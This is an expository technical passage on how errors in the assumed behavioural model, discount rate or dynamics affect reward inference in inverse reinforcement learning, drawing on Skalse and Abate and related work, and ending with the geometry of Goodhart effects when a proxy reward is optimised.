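The theorem doesn't extend to models that give the same policy to rewards a small distance apart. If such rewards can differ by up to ε, the observer may infer a reward at distance ε from t(R), and t(R) may be at distance ε from R. Skalse shows that the guarantee then weakens to 2ε.

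Skalse also points out that when error is measured by distance, a wrong model can give a better guarantee than the correct one. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ lie on opposite sides of R₃, each at distance ε from it, and that the demonstrator behaves identically under all three. An observer who knows this may infer R₁ when the true reward is R₂, an error of almost 2ε. But an observer whose model links that behaviour only to R₃ is never off by more than ε. This cannot happen if the inferred reward must be equivalent to the true one, because if the correct model leaves the reward's equivalence class uncertain, no wrong model can guarantee finding it.

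### How far a reward can move

To apply the theorem, we need to know which transformations move a reward by at most ε. Any change that preserves the policy ordering is free. Any other change must be small compared with L, the length of the canonicalised reward. A STARC distance of ε corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin ε. If we change a vector of length L by an amount x smaller than L, its direction turns by at most the angle whose sine is x/L. The change can therefore be as large as

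L · sin(2 arcsin ε)

which is about 2εL when ε is small.

The conference paper by Skalse and Abate gives the bound as L · sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)), which is about half the one calculated above. Its derivation takes ε to be the full length of the line between the two standardised rewards, but the paper defines the distance as half that length. Skalse's longer version has sin(2 arcsin ε), which matches the calculation above. The conference paper's bound is too strict. Every change within it is safe, but the paper is wrong to say that no larger change is allowed. The only other result in the paper that depends on the bound is a corollary that restates it for the two behavioural models.

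The longer version states the bound only for ε below 0.5. This restriction is necessary, although the paper describes it as a convenience. A trivial reward is exactly 0.5 from every other reward, so at ε = 0.5 a transformation could also replace any reward with zero, a change of size L, which is more than the formula allows.

### A demonstrator with a bias towards one action

Suppose that a demonstrator chooses among three actions in a single state and acts as if the reward for action 2 were 0.3 higher than it is, perhaps out of habit. The observer doesn't know about this bias and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Here t adds 0.3 to the second reward, and the observer infers the true reward plus the bias. The table shows how often the demonstrator takes each action and what the observer infers, for strong and weak preferences.

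| True reward | Choices without the bias | Choices with the bias | Inferred reward | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 67%, 24%, 9% | 61%, 30%, 8% | (1, 0.3, −1) | 9.8° | 0.086 |
| (0.1, 0, −0.1) | 37%, 33%, 30% | 33%, 40%, 27% | (0.1, 0.3, −0.1) | 60° | 0.5 |

The bias changes behaviour by a similar amount in both rows, adding 6 percentage points to the probability of action 2 in the first and 7 in the second. But the error in the inferred reward is about six times as large in the second row. With strong preferences, an agent that fully optimises the inferred reward still correctly takes action 1. With weak preferences, it takes action 2 and loses half of the difference between the best and worst returns.

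Canonicalisation subtracts the average, which turns the bias into (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1), a vector of length 0.245. This vector is at right angles to the true reward, which has length 1.41 in the first row and 0.141 in the second. The tangent of the angle between the true and inferred rewards is therefore 0.173 in the first row and 1.73 in the second.

The first row also lets us check the corrected bound. If we scale the true reward to the most favourable length, changing it by 17% of that length is enough to point it in the direction of the inferred reward. At ε = 0.086, the corrected bound allows exactly this much change, whereas the bound in the conference paper allows only 8.6%.

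Some weak preferences give even worse results. Suppose the true reward is (0, −0.1, 0), so the demonstrator slightly dislikes action 2. The observer infers (0, 0.2, 0), which ranks all policies in the opposite order, and the distance between the two rewards is 1. So if we allow every possible true reward, the Boltzmann-rational model isn't ε-robust to this bias for any ε below 1.

More data would not help the observer, because the behaviour reveals only the sum of the reward and the bias, and every way of dividing that sum between the two predicts the same choices. To find out whether the bias is harmless, the observer needs outside information about its size compared with the demonstrator's preferences.

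### Why a wrong temperature or entropy weight does no harm

A wrong value of β also changes the inferred reward, but only by scaling it. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the product βQ⋆, and doubling every reward doubles Q⋆. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1, the observer infers a reward twice as large as the true one, such as (2, 0, −2) instead of (1, 0, −1). Both rewards order policies the same way, so the distance between them is zero, however wrong the assumed β is.

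The causal entropy model works the same way. Dividing its objective by α doesn't change which policy maximises it, so the policy depends only on R/α. An observer who assumes α = 1 when the true weight is 0.5 again infers twice the true reward.

The value of β can depend on the true reward, so that people with different goals make mistakes at different rates, but it has to be the same in every state. If a demonstrator is careful in some states and careless in others, the observer will overestimate the differences between actions in the first group and underestimate them in the second. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, because the demonstrator still chooses the best actions most often, but its ordering of policies can be wrong.

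Skalse gives a general explanation of this tolerance. A model that guarantees the right policy ordering when it is correct tolerates errors only if its policies also depend on something that doesn't affect the ordering, and the natural candidate is the size of the reward. If a continuous model's policies didn't depend on size, it would assign the same policy to R, R/10, R/100 and so on, and, by continuity, to the zero reward that these approach. This holds for every R, so the model would predict the same behaviour whatever the person wanted. We should therefore expect other continuous models to depend on the size of the reward too, and to have some parameter like β whose value doesn't matter.

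A wrong β gives the observer a wrong estimate of how strong the preferences are. This has no effect on an agent that optimises the inferred reward alone, but it matters if an engineer adds another reward, such as a penalty for using electricity, because the balance between the two depends on their relative sizes.

### Why the optimality model fails

The optimality model violates the definition for small ε even when it is correct. If the demonstrator takes all the best actions equally often and no others, then with one state and three actions there are only seven possible policies, one for each non-empty set of best actions. But there are infinitely many policy orderings, so some rewards with different orderings must lead to the same policy. If two such rewards are a distance E apart, the model violates the second condition for every ε below E, so it isn't ε-robust to any g.

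The same argument works in every environment with finitely many states and actions, except the environment with one state and two actions. That environment has only three orderings, since either action may be better or they may be equal, and each ordering has its own optimal policy.

Skalse expects E to be quite large in most environments but doesn't calculate it. It is easy to calculate for one state and three actions. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both make action 1 the only optimal choice, yet they are 110° apart, a distance of 0.82. As the 0.9 is raised towards 1, the distance approaches 0.87, so the model fails for every ε below 0.87. An observer who always guessed the middle reward, (1, 0, 0), could limit the error to 0.5, and no other guess has a smaller worst-case error.

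Occasional mistakes would give the observer more information. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the reward (1, 0.9, 0) takes action 2 almost as often as action 1, which reveals that the two are nearly equal in value. An optimal demonstrator never takes action 2, so the observer cannot tell whether it is nearly as good as action 1 or far worse.

This matters less to an engineer who only wants the best policy for the same environment. If the demonstrator is optimal, any reward with the same set of optimal policies will do. But even for this purpose, the optimality model doesn't allow for any mistakes by the demonstrator, because the observer assumes that every action the demonstrator ever chooses is optimal.

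### Worst cases and likely cases

One objection to the definition is that it is about the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can make a model fail even if no real person has either of them. With the biased demonstrator, for example, the Boltzmann-rational model fails at every ε below 1, although the error is only 0.086 for someone with the reward (1, 0, −1).

Skalse and Abate respond that the definition can apply to a limited set of plausible rewards rather than to every reward. Suppose the true reward belongs to this set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the observer chooses a reward from the set whenever one explains the behaviour. If f is ε-robust on the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the set might contain all sufficiently simple rewards, which works if people's rewards are probably simple and the observer prefers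 simple explanations.

For the biased demonstrator, the natural restriction is on the strength of the preferences. The bias has length 0.245 after canonicalisation, so by the corrected bound it causes an error of at most 0.1 whenever the canonicalised true reward has length at least 1.23. But the bias can shorten a reward to less than 1.23, and then no reward in the restricted set explains the behaviour. The observer can then safely look outside the set, because all the rewards that fit are equally far from the true one.

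If we draw the three rewards independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the inferred reward is within 0.1 of the true one 71% of the time. This rises to 98.5% with a standard deviation of 5 and falls to 21% with a standard deviation of 0.3. The worst-case error is 1 for all three distributions, so we can't tell from the worst case alone whether a bias is usually harmless or usually serious.

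The probabilistic version needs assumptions about both the true reward and the algorithm. Skalse also considers making assumptions only about how the algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit. This choice makes no difference for the Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models, because all the rewards that fit order policies the same way. It can matter for the optimality model, as the guess of (1, 0, 0) shows, but the largest error is still at least half the distance between the two most different rewards that fit.

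Restricting the set of rewards does not always make the problem easier in a useful way. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only one transition. A wrong discount rate may do no harm there, but only because the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. With richer sets of rewards, it is much harder to show that small errors in the discount rate, the dynamics or the observed policy are harmless.

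Weak preferences also matter in practice, because people are close to indifferent about many of their choices. Errors about such choices lose little reward in absolute terms. An agent that takes action 2 instead of action 1 in the weak-preference example loses only 0.1 per step. But the STARC distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts an error about someone who hardly cares as heavily as one about someone who cares a great deal.

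## Why small errors in policy, discount rate or dynamics can reverse the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate show that a small error in any one of the observed policy, the discount rate or the transition dynamics can make the inferred reward the exact opposite of the true one. An observer who suspects a particular error, such as a bias towards one action, can calculate how it would change the inferred reward. More often the observer knows only that the model of behaviour is roughly right, which does not guarantee that the inferred reward is roughly right too. How much this matters in practice depends on which rewards we consider possible, because the proofs rely on rewards that are either very small or very large.

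### Small errors in the observed policy

Even with a perfect model of behaviour, an observer sees only a limited number of choices, so their estimate of the policy will be slightly off. Skalse and Abate analyse this error together with all others that change the policy only slightly. They measure the change with a distance between policies, such as the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. A behavioural model g is a δ-perturbation of f if it differs from f but the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward R. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the inferred reward stays within ε of the true one for every δ-perturbation g that produces only policies f can also produce.

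This is equivalent to f being ε/δ-separating, which is a property of f alone. A model is ε/δ-separating if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart.

To see why separation is enough, suppose that the true reward is R and the observer infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The policy g(R) is within δ of f(R), so f(R̂) is too. A separating model assigns policies within δ of each other only to rewards within ε of each other, so R̂ is within ε of R.

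Now suppose that f is not separating. Then some R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart although their policies are within δ. Let g swap the two policies and agree with f on all other rewards. This g is a δ-perturbation, but an observer who sees a demonstrator with reward R₁ will infer R₂. (If the two policies are identical, there is nothing to swap, but then f can't tell R₁ from R₂ even when it is correct.)

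The Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the reward changes the policy as little as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. This is because two rewards can be close together as lists of numbers but rank policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses between two actions. It picks the first with probability 0.505 if that action is worth 0.02 more than the second, and with probability 0.495 if it is worth 0.02 less. These two rewards are opposites, at a STARC distance of 1, but the choice probabilities differ by only one percentage point. An observer would need about 27,000 choices to get the sign of the preference right 95% of the time, and with 100 choices would do little better than guessing.

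The same construction works in any environment. We take a non-trivial reward R and shrink both R and −R towards zero. Their policies approach the policy for a reward of zero, so they also approach each other, but the distance between the rewards remains 1.

### The right way to exclude weak preferences

Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not exclude these nearly indifferent agents if size means the length of the raw reward vector. Their theorem still holds if we allow only rewards of one fixed length, because potential shaping can lengthen the reward vector without affecting behaviour.

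With one state and two actions, for example, shaping adds the same number to each action's reward. The rewards (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01) both have length 1.414, but the agent picks the first action with probability 0.505 under the first reward and 0.495 under the second. In larger environments, we can add the same large shaping term to a tiny reward and to its negative, and the two sums have equal length if the term is at right angles to both.

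This suggests measuring a reward's size after canonicalisation, which removes the shaping. If we allow only rewards whose canonicalised length lies between two positive numbers m and M, then by a compactness argument the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to sufficiently small perturbations.

The allowed canonicalised rewards form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, so the set is compact. The pairs of these rewards at a STARC distance of at least ε also form a compact set, because the distance is continuous when rewards near zero are excluded. The two rewards in each such pair give different policies, because the Boltzmann-rational model gives two rewards the same policy only if they have the same canonicalised form. The distance between the two policies is therefore always positive, and since it is continuous, it has a positive minimum δ₀ over this compact set of pairs.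 The model is therefore ε/δ-separating for every δ below δ₀.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes that the allowed set contains every reward of some fixed raw length. The new restriction excludes rewards that consist almost entirely of shaping.

The upper limit M is also necessary. With three actions, the rewards (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10) are 60° apart, but under both, an agent with β = 1 takes the first action more than 99.99% of the time. As with an optimal demonstrator, the observer learns almost nothing about how the other two actions compare.

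For two actions, we can calculate the tolerance directly. If one action is worth at least 1 more than the other, the agent picks it at least 73% of the time, so an error of up to 23 percentage points in the observed policy cannot make the wrong action look better. In larger environments, the compactness argument shows only that some tolerance exists, and it may be tiny. The observer also needs outside evidence that the agent's preferences are neither too weak nor too strong. The agent can still be indifferent about many individual choices, because this restriction applies to the reward as a whole.

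### A slightly wrong discount rate

Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will rarely have exactly the right rate. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ either directly, which earns nothing, or through s₁. The detour is like an offer of money. The agent receives a payment on the way to s₁ and may have to pay something back on the way to s₂. The table compares a gift with a loan.

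| Reward function | s₀ to s₁ | s₁ to s₂ | Value of detour at γ = 0.90 | Value of detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan | 37 | −40 | 1 | −1 |

At a discount rate of 0.90, the two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, with Φ equal to 40 in s₁ and 0 elsewhere, so a person who discounts at this rate behaves identically under both. At 0.95, the repayment weighs more, and the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

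Suppose the person has the loan reward and discounts at 0.90, but the observer assumes they discount at 0.95. The observer sees the person favour the detour and infers a reward that makes the detour worth 1 at 0.95. Under the true reward, the detour is worth −1 at 0.95, so the inferred reward is the opposite of the true one.

Judging both rewards at the person's own rate of 0.90 wouldn't solve the problem. The observer might have inferred a reward of −37 for the first step and 40 for the second, which also makes the detour worth 1 at 0.95. At 0.90, that reward makes the detour worth −1, whereas the true reward makes it worth 1.

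Skalse and Abate prove that a model with even a slightly wrong discount rate is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount rate we use to compute the distance. The result applies to every model whose policy doesn't change under potential shaping at the model's own discount rate. This includes optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy, and they expect it to include any model with exponential discounting. The result holds in every environment with at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state.

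The theorem holds however close the two discount rates are, but only because it allows rewards of any size. To turn a preference of +1 into −1 in the three-state example, the shaping term must be 2 divided by the difference between the rates. This is 40 for a difference of 0.05, 200 for 0.01 and 2,000 for 0.001. If we limit the size of the raw rewards and keep their canonicalised length away from zero, another compactness argument shows that the error in the inferred reward shrinks to zero as the assumed rate approaches the true one. The upper limit must apply to the raw rewards this time, because canonicalisation would hide the large shaping term that causes the error.

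Whether such limits are realistic depends on the choices the person faces. Loans, savings and exercise all involve gains and losses that nearly cancel out and come at different times. When delays are long, a small error in the discount rate can reverse a preference even if the rewards are not large. A reward of 50 after 50 steps is worth 3.8 now at a rate of 0.95 but only 0.26 at 0.90, so it is better than an immediate reward of 1 at the first rate and worse at the second.

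### Where the threshold of 0.5 comes from

The 0.5 in the theorem comes from the triangle inequality. If a person would behave identically under two rewards at distance 1 from each other, the observer infers the same reward R̂ in both cases. The distances from R̂ to the two rewards must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

The proof uses a pure shaping term and its negative, and under either reward the person is indifferent between all policies. Similar pairs also exist for people with definite preferences. We can add a shaping term to any reward, or subtract it, without changing the person's behaviour. As we increase the term's size, the distance between the two resulting rewards approaches 1.

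An observer can guarantee a distance of 0.5 without any data by always inferring a trivial reward. The theorem is therefore stronger than it may look, given that a distance of 0.5 is an angle of only 60°.

An observer who infers a non-trivial reward can do even worse. If two true rewards point in opposite directions, the inferred reward R̂ is at least 90° from one of them, a distance of at least 0.707. In the loan example, the distance is 1.

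### Slightly wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove a corresponding theorem for the transition function, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. If a model's policy doesn't change under S′-redistribution, the model is not ε-robust to any error in the transition function for any ε below 0.5. The assumed and true dynamics need only differ for one action in one state. We can then choose rewards for the possible next states that average 0 under one set of dynamics and 1 under the other, and multiply them by any number. Adding these rewards doesn't change how a person acts under the first set, but under the second set they can outweigh the rest of the reward.

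Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. On dry ground, the agent moves as it intends. On ice, it moves straight ahead or along either neighbouring diagonal, with equal probability. The following rewards, which depend only on the direction the agent actually moves, have the property they describe.

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
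|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On ice, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. So an observer who watches someone on ice can't tell the two rewards apart, even with the right model of the ice. On dry ground the diagonal movements never happen, so A rewards going right and B rewards going left. A robot that learns the wrong reward on ice will go the wrong way on dry ground. An observer who mistakes the ice for dry ground makes the same error even if the robot stays where it is.

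Here too, a smaller difference in the dynamics requires larger rewards. If the agent goes straight 90% of the time on ice, B must give a reward of 19 instead of 2 for moving diagonally to the right. At 99%, it must give 199.

### Restricted rewards and several environments

Both theorems depend on pairs of rewards that are equivalent under one discount rate or transition function and far apart under another. Skalse and Abate note that we might avoid these results by restricting rewards to a class that contains no such pairs. But the true reward must also belong to that class.

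If the reward can depend only on the state and action, A and B are no longer possible, because they distinguish between different outcomes of the same action. The loan is still possible, since its transitions are deterministic. A reward that depends only on the current state rules out the loan too, because if the agent stays in s₂ for ever, the value of the detour is γ(R(s₁) − R(s₂)), which has the same sign at every discount rate. But such a reward can't penalise an action directly, for example for the fuel a car uses when it accelerates. The choice between a small reward now and a large one after 50 steps can also still depend on the discount rate, because both rewards can be assigned to states.

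*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another condition, from 2026 work by van der Laan and colleagues. If the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, such as always taking a "do nothing" action with zero reward, the behaviour identifies the reward exactly. Shaping would generally give this action a nonzero reward, so the condition rules out shaping. In the three-state example, the condition means that the forced move from s₁ to s₂ must have zero reward, which leaves only the gift. If the person actually faces a loan, the condition is false and the observer confidently infers the wrong reward.

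Combining data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity of the reward, according to a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that Skalse cites. Suppose the observer knows that waiting earns nothing and also sees the person consider a loan due after two steps. At the person's discount rate of 0.90, this loan is worth 37 − 0.81 × 40 = 4.6, whereas the gift is still worth 1, so the two environments together distinguish the gift from the loan.

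However, they don't correct a wrong discount rate. An observer who assumes 0.95 can fit both values perfectly with a payment of 73 and a repayment of 75.8. The one-step loan is then worth 1 at 0.95, but its true value at that rate is −1. In principle, a third loan, due after three steps, would expose the mistake, because the observer predicts a value of 8.02 and the true value is 7.84. But at β = 1 the person would accept with probability 99.961% instead of the predicted 99.967%, and no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. The observer would learn more from loans that the person is unsure about.

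*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learning from an imperfect expert across environments with different dynamics. It assumes that a reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour, and shows that the learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the expert does, apart from sampling error. This assumption resembles the condition for ε-robustness, which is that the demonstrator acts like the assumed model with a slightly different reward. It covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, but generally not one with a different discount rate, because no single reward explains that expert's choices in every environment under the assumed rate.

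### Algorithms for a mismatch in the dynamics

The theorem about dynamics concerns the worst error in the reward, and a small loss of return may be enough for an engineer. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another. They allow only rewards that depend on the state, and use a causal entropy algorithm that looks for a policy visiting each state as often as the expert does. They compare the learner's true return with what it would have achieved by watching an expert in its own environment, and prove that the difference is at most

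γ · Rmax · D / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward. D measures the mismatch by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities for each state and action, and taking the largest total.

If 1% of the probability moves from one next state to another, D is 0.02. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, which is 9% of the range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 and the range is 200, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

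A small example from the paper shows where the loss comes from. The expert can try to reach a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, or go to a bad state, with a reward of −1, and stays in whichever it reaches. If the expert's attempts to reach the good state fail 10% of the time and the learner's never fail, the learner has to go to the bad state on purpose 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the learner's return from 9 to 7.2. Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight. The loss in this example does grow in proportion to D, but the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss.

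The robust algorithm trains the learner against an opponent, which takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If this probability is 10% in the example, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can then always choose the good state, and the loss disappears.

In tests on five grid environments, the standard algorithm did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed closer to the best achievable return. The robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. It also needs a rough estimate of the mismatch to set the opponent's strength. With too weak an opponent, performance falls in proportion to the mismatch, as with the standard algorithm, and with too strong an opponent, the learner is unnecessarily cautious.

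All of this is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The restriction to state-based rewards rules out S′-redistribution. The bound applies only to one trained policy in one known environment, so it doesn't show that the learned reward would rank other policies correctly.

### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion than Skalse and Abate. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and the observer picks the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the model of behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

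Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. If actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. In their construction, the demonstrator overvalues tiny regions around exactly the actions that end up in the data. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because its bias would have to fit the data before the data are collected.

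Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere, as a function of the parameters, by at least some amount c > 0. A parameter that fits almost as well as the best one must then be close to it. Under these assumptions

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

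where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits, at the true parameters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the model of behaviour should improve the reward.

This bound and the continuity theorem can both hold in the same example. Let θ be the value of the first of two actions minus the value of the second. Suppose θ is 0.02, so the assumed model predicts that the demonstrator picks the first action with probability 0.505, but a slight bias lowers the probability to 0.495. The observer then infers that θ is −0.02. The KL divergence is 0.0002 and c is about 0.25, so the bound on the squared error is 0.0016, which equals the actual squared error of 0.04². This error is very small by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by the STARC distance.

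The assumptions also exclude the rewards that cause problems with discount rates and dynamics. If every entry of the reward is unknown, shaping changes the parameters without changing any action's probability. The log-probability is therefore flat in that direction, so no positive c exists. Very strong preferences also force c to be small, because the curvature approaches zero as the agent becomes nearly certain of its choice. For two actions, c is at most 0.20 if θ can be as large as 1, and at most 0.007 if it can be as large as 5.

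Hong and colleagues expect log-concavity to hold for many natural biases, but they give a counterexample. In a 3 × 3 grid, going up from the centre is the best move when a parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As the parameter increases, an agent that usually makes the best move becomes less likely to go up and then more likely again, which violates log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it normally holds.

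The paper also bounds the divergence that a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the dynamics can cause. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the error, but the constants of proportionality are large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 40. For comparison, the divergence of a deterministic choice from a fair coin toss is 0.69.

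The experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three small grids, an agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3, avoiding lava on the way, or choose a closer waypoint with a reward of 1. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the reward at the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go astray, and others discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, a small divergence from the assumed model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

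The team found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. The team collected games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. When the team moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play to the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

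In all these tests, the observer had to infer only one number, and no value of that number could reverse the reward. For example, a wrong estimate could misplace the landing pad, but the inferred reward would still favour landing. The results are encouraging for tasks where designers know the form of the reward and lack only a few details. They don't cover a search over all reward functions, which is the case Skalse and Abate analyse.

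### People who do not discount exponentially

A more realistic model of discounting doesn't remove the problem. Hyperbolic discounters give a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k > 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine what an observer can learn from such people even with exactly the right model of their behaviour.

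In Skalse and Abate's example, a person with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. At any point before exercising, the person can go home for 0. From the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. They distinguish three ways to handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it.

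Suppose a different naïve person gets a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 afterwards. As with the first person, buying looks worth 1 and exercising looks worth −1, so the two behave identically. But the first person wants to be fit and keeps putting it off, while the second likes having a membership and dislikes exercise. An assistant that discounts exponentially at 0.9 should help the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell from their behaviour which is which.

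Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps and some choice of action affects the next state. If a person and an assistant weight the next step differently relative to the present one, then for every reward there is another that leads the person to behave identically but has different optimal policies for the assistant. If the person discounts with k = 1, this applies to an assistant with any exponential rate except 0.5. At 0.5, the problem still occurs in some environments, because the two kinds of discounting weight later steps differently.

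In these results, the observer models the person correctly. The problem arises because the assistant plans with a different discount function from the person's. It would disappear if the assistant copied the person's inconsistent discounting, but the assistant would then copy the person's procrastination too. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount function, although their theorem on exponential rates suggests that the problem would get worse.

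### Tests with simulated and recorded behaviour

Worst-case theorems can't show how often ordinary biases cause large errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such biases using simulated agents in random environments and a driving task. They compared an observer who knew each agent's type of irrationality with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. This error resembles the one in the loan example, but it doesn't require enormous rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse adds that the errors in these experiments became smaller when the model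 was less wrong, which agrees with the results of Hong and colleagues.

More recent tests suggest that adjusting the usual parameters doesn't make up for a wrong model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulated drivers with limited attention and fitted their behaviour with a standard model that assumes unlimited attention. The model used the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and the researchers fitted its temperature, rate of random choices, discount rate and an additional reward. The best fit still missed several key features of the driving. An observer can tell from a poor fit that something is wrong, but not in the loan example, where the wrong discount rate fits the behaviour perfectly.

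Benac and colleagues try to measure one source of error instead of assuming it is absent. Their algorithm estimates how much information the decision-maker may have had that is missing from the data. They applied it to simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive care records. The intensive care records contain no true reward to compare with, so the algorithm can detect a possible gap in those data but not the resulting error in the reward.

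*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, which may be suboptimal in any way, instead of choosing a behavioural model by hand. This requires training examples with known rewards, and the predictions can be only as good as the match between those examples and the people the system is later used on.

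## Why optimising a proxy reward first helps and then harms

Optimising a misspecified reward can cause a Goodhart drop, which Karwowski and colleagues explain with the geometry of the occupancy polytope. Early in training, the agent mostly gives up actions that are bad under both the proxy and the true reward. Once those are gone, further optimisation may favour actions that raise the proxy return but lower the true return.

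### Steepest ascent in the polytope

Karwowski and colleagues model optimisation as steepest ascent, which always changes the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. As before, let r₁ and r₂ be the projections of the true reward and the proxy, with an angle θ between them. In the interior of the polytope, the path can move in any direction, so it follows r₂. Moving a distance x raises the proxy return by x|r₂| and changes the true return by x|r₁| cos θ. If θ is below 90°, both returns therefore rise linearly on this first stretch, and they are perfectly correlated even if θ is 89°.

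Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where one entry of the occupancy measure is zero because the policy has stopped taking some action in some state. The entry can't become negative, so the path turns and follows the projection of r₂ onto the face. The true return may keep rising or may fall in this new direction. The path may turn again at further faces until it reaches a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

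### An example with three actions

Suppose there is one state and three actions, and the agent starts by choosing uniformly at random. We measure return per step, so the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The proxy reward is (1, 0.8, −1.8) and the true reward is (0.6, 1.2, −1.8). Both rewards average zero across the three actions, so projection leaves them unchanged, and the angle between them is 14.6°.

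The uniform policy has a return of 0 under both rewards. Steepest ascent adds a growing multiple t of the proxy to the probabilities:

(1/3 + t, 1/3 + 0.8t, 1/3 − 1.8t)

The third probability reaches zero at t = 0.185, where the policy is (0.519, 0.481, 0). The proxy return is now 0.904, and the true return is 0.6 × 0.519 + 1.2 × 0.481 = 0.889.

From here the agent can only shift probability between the first two actions. The proxy reward is 0.2 higher for the first action, so the path runs along the edge of the triangle to (1, 0, 0). But the true reward is 0.6 higher for the second action, so the true return falls steadily to 0.6. This part of the path raises the proxy return by less than 0.1 and undoes about a third of the true return's earlier gain.

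### When a face makes harm possible

Let n be the direction perpendicular to the face, pointing out of the polytope, and let ψ be the angle between r₂ and n. The face blocks the part of r₂ along n, so the path follows the rest, in a direction m at an angle of 90° − ψ to r₂.

The true return falls if r₁ is more than 90° from m. We can turn from r₁ to m by way of r₂, first through θ and then through 90° − ψ, so r₁ is at most θ + 90° − ψ from m. If θ is no larger than ψ, this is at most 90°, and the true return can't fall. Harm on the face is therefore possible only if

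θ > ψ

We can call ψ the critical angle of the face. In the example, n points along (1, 1, −2) and the critical angle is 3.7°, well below the 14.6° between the rewards. (Where several faces meet, the same calculation works if n is the direction of the part of r₂ that they jointly block.)

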